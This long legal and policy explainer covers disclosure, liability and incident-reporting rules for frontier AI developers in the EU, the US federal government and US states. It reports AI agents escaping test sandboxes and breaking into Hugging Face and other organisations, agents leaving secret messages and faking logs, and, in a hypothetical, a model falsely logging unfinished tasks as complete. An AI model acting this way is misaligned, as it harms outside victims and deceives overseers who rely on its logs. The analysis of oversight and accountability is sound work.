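Two recipients were named in October, when AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote that lawyers disputed how far the act reached. Part of the difficulty is that the act exempts some research and development before a product's release but still requires developers of the most powerful models to manage the risks of developing them.

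The Commission received the replies on 24 November and had so far imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

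The Commission had therefore announced no finding against either company, and no result of the copyright requests seems to be public. Customers and insurers know that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions and received answers, but they can't tell whether the answers were satisfactory. Even if the Commission opened formal proceedings, they would learn only that it had decided to investigate further.

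### Evidence under the new Product Liability Directive

An injured person may be able to get documents that customers and insurers can't demand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, so court procedures will vary.

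Which directive applies depends on when the product went on the market. If the software firm released its dispatch agent in October 2026 and the agent injures someone in 2027, the 1985 directive will ordinarily still apply, and it has no comparable rules on evidence. A substantial modification after 9 December 2026 could bring the software under the new rules.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. Suppose the dispatch agent breaks into the warehouse's computers and restarts a conveyor belt, which crushes a worker's hand. The worker loses €60,000 in earnings, and the warehouse company loses €2 million in business. The worker can claim under the directive, but the company would have to rely on a contract or on ordinary national law. The directive also does not cover property used only for professional purposes. An insurer that has paid the worker can take over the worker's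 claim if national law or a contract allows it.

The worker could sue the software firm as the agent's manufacturer. The developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component that the firm had integrated into the agent.

To obtain the defendant's evidence, the worker must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A warehouse log showing that the agent entered the control system just before the conveyor started would probably be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The worker might get test results on unauthorised break-ins, for example, but not the developer's entire archive. The court can also order the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

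The developer's copy of its Model Report could fall within such an order. The directive has no exception for documents that a company has also given to a regulator, and Article 78 restricts what officials do with the papers, not what the developer does with its own. The developer might still object that the report is irrelevant, for example because it concerns a later version of the model.

The worker ordinarily has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

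- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The worker shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The worker shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Refusing to hand over the test results could therefore leave the developer worse off than disclosing them. The worker might also argue that a breach of the AI Act amounts to a breach of a mandatory safety requirement. That argument would be easier to make about a rule on preventing cyberattacks than about one on publishing training data, which is unrelated to an injury like a crushed hand.

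Once the worker has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The directive also requires the court to presume the defect or its causal role if, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the worker shows that it is likely. A court might do so if the records showed that the agent had restarted the conveyor but experts couldn't explain why the model did it.

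The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The developer might produce logs showing that a warehouse employee restarted the conveyor by hand, or the software firm might prove that an intruder had taken control of the agent.

Trade secrets do not automatically prevent disclosure. The court must consider the legitimate interests of both sides and of third parties when deciding what to order. If it orders a developer to disclose a secret, it can keep the information confidential during and after the case, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend part of a hearing. The worker's lawyer and technical expert might then read the test results in full, while the warehouse, the freight company and its insurer could not.

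## United States federal filings: model review before release and share registration

The US has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so developers have no general duty to document their models for federal officials. Some give the government confidential information anyway. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI submitted its Astra model to the White House's voluntary review and sent a draft share registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares.

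Customers cannot read the results of the model review or the draft registration statement. OpenAI would have to publish the registration statement before it marketed shares to the public, but no known rule requires anyone to publish a review of a model.

### The June order

President Trump signed the executive order behind the review on 2 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order sets a maximum of 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A developer could presumably offer a week and still take part.

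The review covers only models that reach a threshold on a classified benchmark. Under the order, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology must build the benchmark, and the National Security Agency sets the threshold. According to Semafor, the framework concerns cybersecurity risks, and people familiar with it told Politico that it would apply only to the top products of US developers. If the freight company's dispatch software runs on a cheaper or Chinese model, the company should assume that no federal review took place.

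The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, so it gives officials no power to block a release. If officials find during a review that a model can break into hospital networks, they can ask the developer to delay the release, and a new "clearinghouse" under the Treasury can help the hospitals fix the weakness.

Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model before other customers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank, warned that an administration could use such powers against companies in conflict with it. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. Customers can therefore infer little from who gets early access, since officials may have chosen partners for reasons unrelated to safety.

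### Who has read the framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report by tportal based on Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft. The White House would give the criteria for covered models, and its method for assessing their hacking abilities, only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

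Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition that asked for publication in September. As Stan described it, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed. A small company can't plan a release date if it doesn't know whether its next model will be covered. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued more broadly to CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

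Officials have offered little public defence of the secrecy. In a Semafor column, Albergotti conceded that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research, and suggested that the government doesn't yet have much to hide. He may be right, but if the tests are too immature to publish, customers have little reason to trust the review.

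The argument for keeping the test questions secret is stronger, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But that doesn't explain why the government can't publish how long a review typically takes or what officials do when a model worries them. By early December the White House did not appear to have published the framework, apart from the mostly greyed-out pages it gave Protect Democracy.

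### What "reviewed by the government" can mean

Suppose the developer's salesperson tells the software firm that the US government reviewed the model before release. The statement would be true in each of these cases:

- Officials tested the model for 30 days and found nothing that worried them.
- Officials found that the model could break into a widely used payment system, and the developer released it anyway.
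- Officials had access for four days and ran only a few tests.
- Officials tested an early version, and the developer then trained the model further.

The firm can conclude that the developer let officials examine some version of the model. It can also guess that somebody thought the model might be powerful enough to meet the threshold, which is a reason to be more careful about giving the model access to other companies' computers. It can't conclude that the model passed, because the public doesn't know whether the review has a pass mark.

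The firm could ask which version officials tested, for how long, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The developer may be unable to answer if a non-disclosure agreement binds it as well as the officials. According to tportal, the framework was expected to set standards for such agreements. California's confidentiality rules, by contrast, leave a developer free to share its own filing.

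If the developer lied to the firm about the review, the firm would struggle to find out, since the government doesn't have to say who took part. Lying to the reviewers would be riskier, because a developer that knowingly made a materially false statement to officials could face prosecution under general federal criminal law, even though the review is voluntary. The firm therefore has some reason to believe the developer told officials the truth, but it still doesn't know what the developer told them.

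### The accord on internal controls and auditors

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the administration on internal controls and outside auditors. They met officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team overseeing the safety of its models by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

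None of these milestones requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, send them to the government or even name the auditor. In February 2027 a customer may therefore know that its developer has an auditor but not what the auditor found. Illinois will require published audit reports, but its audit duty doesn't begin until 2028. Until then, the software firm could ask for the accord auditor's report when it negotiates its contract.

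The companies did agree to announce one document. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state media report that quotes the White House statement at length, describes it as a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls, due by 31 December. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is the risk the warehouse faces. If a developer promises in its roadmap to have a new monitoring system by June 2027, the software firm can ask in July whether it is running.

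The accord is a pledge, and the reported milestones include no penalty for missing a date. But every signatory except OpenAI is a listed company or belongs to one. If a listed company told investors that its auditor had found no serious problems when the auditor had found several, its shareholders might be able to sue.

### How a draft registration statement becomes public

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time usually files a registration statement, Form S-1, that describes its business, finances, management and risks. The company can submit a draft confidentially and revise it in response to SEC staff comments before competitors see its accounts. It can also drop the plan without publishing anything.

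Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft share registration on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. Both companies used an SEC rule that permits a short notice of a planned offering. Neither had to reveal that its draft existed. OpenAI explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). According to ECNS, OpenAI had not decided when to list its shares.

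The company must publish its registration statement and the earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before its "road show", a series of presentations to investors. Readers can then compare the versions and see, for example, whether a warning about the company's models became more specific. The SEC normally releases its staff's comments and the company's replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect.

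Anthropic has now gone through these steps. The dates after October come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What outsiders could newly read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Submitted a confidential draft | A notice that the draft existed |
| 26 October | Filed publicly | The 335-page statement |
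| 2 November | Amended the statement | Third-quarter results |
| 10 November | Set a price range | $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | Set the final price | $83 a share |
| 19 November | Began trading on Nasdaq | The market price |

Outsiders therefore waited almost five months to read the statement, but they had it for more than three weeks before Anthropic sold any shares in the offering. Large institutions can hear from a company earlier, because SEC rules allow private talks to gauge their interest.

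SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, but they don't verify every fact or decide whether its shares are a good investment. Federal law bans anyone from telling buyers that the SEC has approved the shares or found the registration statement accurate. No similar rule is known to stop a developer from citing a White House review in its advertising.

### Liability to buyers of shares

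Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The others can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives the banks a reason to question the developer closely before the sale.

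Investors ordinarily don't have to prove that they read the statement, which gives them a large advantage over the freight company. The company usually has to show that it relied on a false claim in a system card before it can recover anything.

Suppose a registration statement claimed that the developer's agents had never broken into an outside company's computers, although its staff knew of two cases. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 and sued when they were worth $60 each would have lost $51,500. But section 11 caps the purchase price used to calculate damages at the offering price of $83, so she could recover at most $23,000. The company could reduce this further by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the loss.

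Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, so damages of $10 a share on all of them would total $9.8 billion, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer's lawyers therefore have much more reason to check a sentence about incidents in a registration statement than the same sentence in a confidential state filing.

The investor may have trouble showing that her shares came from the offering. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that people suing under section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Someone who bought on the exchange that day might therefore have bought an employee's existing share.

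Section 11 protects only people who buy the shares. If the freight company loses $2 million because its dispatch agent malfunctions, it can't sue under this section, however misleading the registration statement was. Its insurer could sue if it had bought Anthropic shares, but only over the fall in their value, not over the claim it paid.

### What Anthropic's statement says about its models

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its statement to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that its models might develop faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that a serious incident involving another company's AI could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which would hurt its business.

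Several warnings in Anthropic's filing are relevant to the freight company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that models might act against a user's intentions, for example by gaining access to other parties' systems, and might "resist shutdown". Anthropic also acknowledged that people could sue it over harm its models caused, and that if it used its models to build their successors, flaws could pass to the new models and be "difficult to detect or remediate".

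According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also said in the statement that attackers might get around its filters and monitoring, that these safeguards might become outdated, and that someone might switch them off by accident. It added that it checks customers' identities differently depending on how they reach its models. A software firm that buys access through a cloud provider could reasonably ask which checks apply to the provider's other customers.

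Anthropic cited a September 2025 case in which, it said, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company also gave the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from autonomous AI.

These examples matter legally because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's investors sue over filings that presented the misuse of personal data only as a possibility, although the company allegedly knew it had occurred. Anthropic would have taken a similar risk if it had described break-ins by its models only as something that might happen.

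Anthropic's IPO filing warns that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The risk factors also include the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These passages help investors judge how a dispute with the government might affect the share price. Customers can't learn from them what Anthropic has reported to regulators about its models, and securities law doesn't require the company to reproduce its confidential safety filings in a share registration.

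### How candid the statement is

The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". The site said that talking about the risk had helped set the company apart from rivals, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign a document describing it. It cited Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had recently put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%.

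Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal business. An investor might argue that leaving out an estimate like Hubinger's was misleading. Anthropic could answer that the estimate was one employee's opinion, that he had published it himself, and that the filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic would have the stronger case, since a company doesn't have to adopt its most worried expert's forecast. The threat of liability does more to keep filings accurate about facts that a court can check, such as whether a break-in happened, than about forecasts.

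It also does little to hold a company to its promises. According to Zvi, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. If Anthropic sincerely planned to do so in November and dropped the evaluators a year later, its original statement would still not have been false. A customer who cares about the evaluators should make their access a term of its contract.

The statement is also of limited use to customers because it describes the whole company. That suits an investor, who needs to know that break-ins could lead to lawsuits. The software firm needs to know how often the particular model it rents tries to use passwords nobody gave it, and a system card is a better place to look for that.

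### OpenAI's draft

OpenAI's draft registration statement was still confidential in early December. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety. By December the company had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which relayed a Financial Times report. If OpenAI began its road show on 1 April, it would have to publish the statement by 17 March. If it abandoned the listing, it might never publish the draft.

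OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors in that round have to decide without a public registration statement. They can demand information before they pay and sue for fraud if OpenAI deceives them, but they can't sue under section 11, because the shares aren't registered.

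## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: who was told, and when

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers. California's rule on reporting critical safety incidents was in force the whole time, but no developer is known to have filed a report under it about any of these break-ins. Outsiders learned of them from the developers, the victims, journalists and, later, a lawsuit by the state.

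| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | By 16 July from Hugging Face; date of OpenAI's notice unknown | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September | The same notice, since the portal is the government's | Unknown, but by 16 November |
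| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after press reports |

"Unknown" means only that no date is public. Anthropic, for example, may have told its three victims well before 30 July.

### How Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. During the test, agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says it lasted roughly two and a half days.

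Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes what followed. OpenAI, apparently unaware of its role, contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack's effects. On 19 July it found signs of a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

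Hugging Face's customers had to wait longer to learn about their own files. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company was still assessing the effects on customers and partners when it published its first notice. It added its findings about customers' content 11 days later, on 27 July.

The date of OpenAI's discovery is open to dispute. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the incident with OpenAI's permission, but their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated. A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" is hard to enforce when the developer supplies most of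 the evidence about what it knew.

### The other incidents

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Australian officials reportedly learned only on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, that the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was involved. OpenAI told them quickly if it discovered the access in early September, but waited more than two months if it knew in June.

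Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced them to misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems that summer.

Google's case shows that outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers might also have had them. Google reportedly confirmed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, two months before KQED's warning.

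The table probably leaves out many incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI told California's Attorney General it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Some of these incidents may not have been break-ins, since an agent can escape a test without entering anyone else's computers. But Inc. Russia, summarising the complaint, wrote that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some involving employees' personal data, and that most of these cases had never become public.

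In September, OpenAI announced a process for publishing simple incidents within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. That would be a large improvement, since Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May and published more than three months later. But complex cases can take longer, particularly those involving third parties, so a break-in at another company may have no fixed deadline.

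### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature requires frontier developers to report four types of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Type of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
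| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far below either level |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the model's conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

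Only the fourth type could cover the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the models passed the computing threshold, which OpenAI is best placed to confirm, the state would have to establish three things.

The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought this was possible but uncertain. The agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR's report in late August supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local's account of the report, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could argue that they did this to pass the test and not to escape monitoring,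 but a faked log deceives anyone who relies on it, whatever the agents' reason for faking it.

Second, the deception must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion fits another case KQED described, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to try to escape its closed test environment. But Mythos went further than asked, and it isn't clear that the exclusion would cover the extra steps.

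Third, the model's conduct must have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The state could answer that this requirement concerns risk, not damage already done. About 700 agents had coordinated an attack on an outside company, and OpenAI didn't recognise them as its own until a week after the attack ended. Similar agents attacking a hospital network or a power grid might cause far more harm.

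After METR's report, the argument that OpenAI had to report the incident is stronger than it was in July. It could still fail on the third point, because the law doesn't specify how much additional risk is "material" or how an incident demonstrates it.

If the freight company's dispatch agent breaks into the warehouse's computers and causes $3 million of damage without injuring anyone, the first three types don't apply. The fourth doesn't apply either if the agent hid nothing from the model's developer. The developer could learn of the break-in the same day and have no duty to report it to any of the three states.

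### Whether OpenAI filed anything with California

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the faked logs, and no later decision by the office is known. His statement is the view of the agency that receives the reports, and a court could disagree.

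His statement also leaves open whether OpenAI told the office anything. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them or give a date. OpenAI could have filed a voluntary report or mentioned the incident in a summary of internal risk, and either document would be exempt from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

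State attorneys general have mostly obtained information by demanding it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear in an investigation of deceptive trade practices. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by several states. California served its own subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and sued on 16 November.

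The California Attorney General complained that OpenAI had answered mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the Attorney General was reading redacted documents, much as a customer would. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the office, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

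The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state can therefore pursue OpenAI without first proving that the break-in was a critical safety incident. It is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The lawsuit also made public the 80 losses of control, which no customer could have learned about from Cal OES.

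### Whether the definition is too narrow

Arnold and Llerena argue that states should require reports of the most serious failures, such as model theft or loss of control, even when nobody has been hurt. A developer may not know whether an incident shows increased risk until someone investigates, but under the present definition the developer has to decide this before reporting. They suggest a simple early notice, followed by a fuller report once the developer has contained the problem.

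Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, because a small office could miss a serious case among hundreds of reports about agents that briefly opened a forbidden website. But it does not justify excluding a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company. A rule that covered only agents entering outsiders' computers would exclude most trivial cases.

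About a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* pointed out that neither OpenAI's incident nor those at Anthropic and Meta had triggered the existing law.

### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
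| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning such facts |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
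| Notice to victims, customers or insurers | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If the Hugging Face break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had discovered everything it needed to know on 20 July, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, before either date. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because most of the delay came before OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack.

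New York and Illinois make it harder for a developer to wait for certainty before reporting. If its staff find logs on Monday morning that strongly suggest a reportable incident, the 72 hours probably start then, even if the investigation takes another month. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended.

The reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. California and New York also call for the report to show whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of the three states expressly requires the developer to name the victim, so an official who wanted to warn the victim might not know whom to call.

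The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. If an agent had taken over the warehouse's conveyor belts and might crush someone, the developer would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law doesn't require the developer to warn the warehouse, though the police presumably would.

New York and Illinois may eventually let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state designates one as equivalent or stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), DIGIT would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as federal officials. The Illinois act has no such requirement. Whether a victim received notice would then depend on the federal rule.

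### What the annual reports will reveal

The public may learn something from the states' anonymised annual reports. California's begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. An incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 might therefore not appear in the state's report for almost two years.

California's first report might list no critical safety incidents for 2026, because Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. A reader who didn't know the definition might conclude that it had been a quiet year, although OpenAI admitted that year to more than 80 losses of control. Cal OES could avoid this by explaining how narrow the category is.

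The figures will also be hard to add together. Suppose a developer reports one incident to all three states in March 2027, and each state later publishes "one incident involving deception of a developer". Because the names are removed, a reader can't tell whether there was one incident or three. An insurer that counted three would overstate how often such incidents happen.

Removing names may not hide much when so few companies are covered. If California reported that hundreds of agents at one developer had attacked an AI platform in July, readers could tell which developer it was. To keep the report anonymous, officials would have to remove the details that make it useful, such as the month, the kind of victim and how the agents escaped. The most informative parts may therefore be those that don't describe particular incidents. Reports from New York and Illinois must include any recommended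 changes to the law, and a recommendation to widen the definition of an incident would suggest that officials were missing incidents they wanted to know about.

### Other duties to give notice

Data-breach laws can require notice to people outside government, but they mostly apply to the organisation whose data was taken. KQED noted that California law makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, but that AI developers have no similar duty to tell the public when their models escape. If an agent breaks into a company, that company may have to notify people even though the agent's developer does not.

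Since January 2026, California law has generally required a company to tell affected Californians about a breach within 30 days of discovering it. The law covers certain kinds of personal information, such as names with Social Security numbers. In the EU, the organisation responsible for personal data must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A company listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident on its own systems within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

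These deadlines start when the victim learns enough about the breach, so they do not start while only the developer knows. If Australian officials did not notice the June access themselves, any notice to the people whose records were involved had to wait until after 10 September.

The EU comes closer to requiring a prompt report from the developer. Signatories of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise an initial report to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Cyberattacks are included, whether or not anyone is injured. But the code's deadline does not give the victim a right to a copy of the report.

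Suppose the freight company's agent copies payroll records, including Social Security numbers, for 300 Californian drivers from the warehouse's computers on 1 March. The developer finds out on 3 March, and the warehouse on 10 March. The warehouse must generally tell the drivers by 9 April, and its insurance policy may require it to notify its insurer sooner. California's breach law would probably not require the developer to tell the warehouse on 3 March, because the breached system was the warehouse's. If the agent had copied only delivery schedules, the breach law would not have required anyone to give notice.

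## What a business customer can rely on

The state laws don't require developers to warn customers, so a customer that suffers a loss has to rely on what the developer published, what its own supplier promised, and whatever a court later orders either of them to hand over.

In this invented example, a California hospital group pays a software vendor $400,000 a year for an agent that books follow-up appointments for patients with abnormal scans. The vendor built the agent on a frontier model rented from a large frontier developer, also in California. In January 2027, a month before releasing the model, the developer sends Cal OES an internal-use risk summary that describes a fault. On long tasks, the model sometimes records a failed step as complete and writes a false log entry, and the developer's monitoring usually misses this.

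The hospital signs its contract in March. In June its booking system starts to time out, and over the summer the agent records 240 appointments it never made. Staff notice the problem in August. The hospital spends $1.8 million tracing the patients and running extra clinics, and doctors diagnose one patient's cancer three months late.

| Document | What the hospital could have known in March | Its claim after the failure |
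|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Whatever the developer chose to write about record-keeping, possibly nothing | Misrepresentation, if a false or misleading passage influenced the purchase |
| Redaction notice | That text was missing, roughly what kind, and why | Misrepresentation, if the notice misdescribed the missing text |
| Internal-use risk summary | Nothing | Normally none, though the summary may prove what the developer knew |
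| Incident report | Nothing | Probably none for a failure to file one |
| Vendor contract | All its terms | Breach of contract, if the vendor promised accurate records or notice of faults |

### The transparency report

To win a fraud claim, the hospital must prove several things. In *Pasternack v Laboratory Corp. of Am. Holdings* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals listed them, and California's list is similar:

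- The defendant misrepresented a material fact or left one out.
- It knew that what it said was false.
- It meant the other party to rely on it.
- The other party did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
- The other party suffered a loss as a result.

Suppose the developer states in its system card, which doubles as its transparency report, that the model "accurately reports whether it has completed a task", but the January summary shows that the developer knew otherwise. Suppose also that the developer published the card for customers to read, and that the hospital's purchasing officer copied the sentence into her written evaluation. The hospital would then have a strong claim. The claim would be weak if the developer had only called the model "our most dependable yet", because courts treat vague praise as sales talk.

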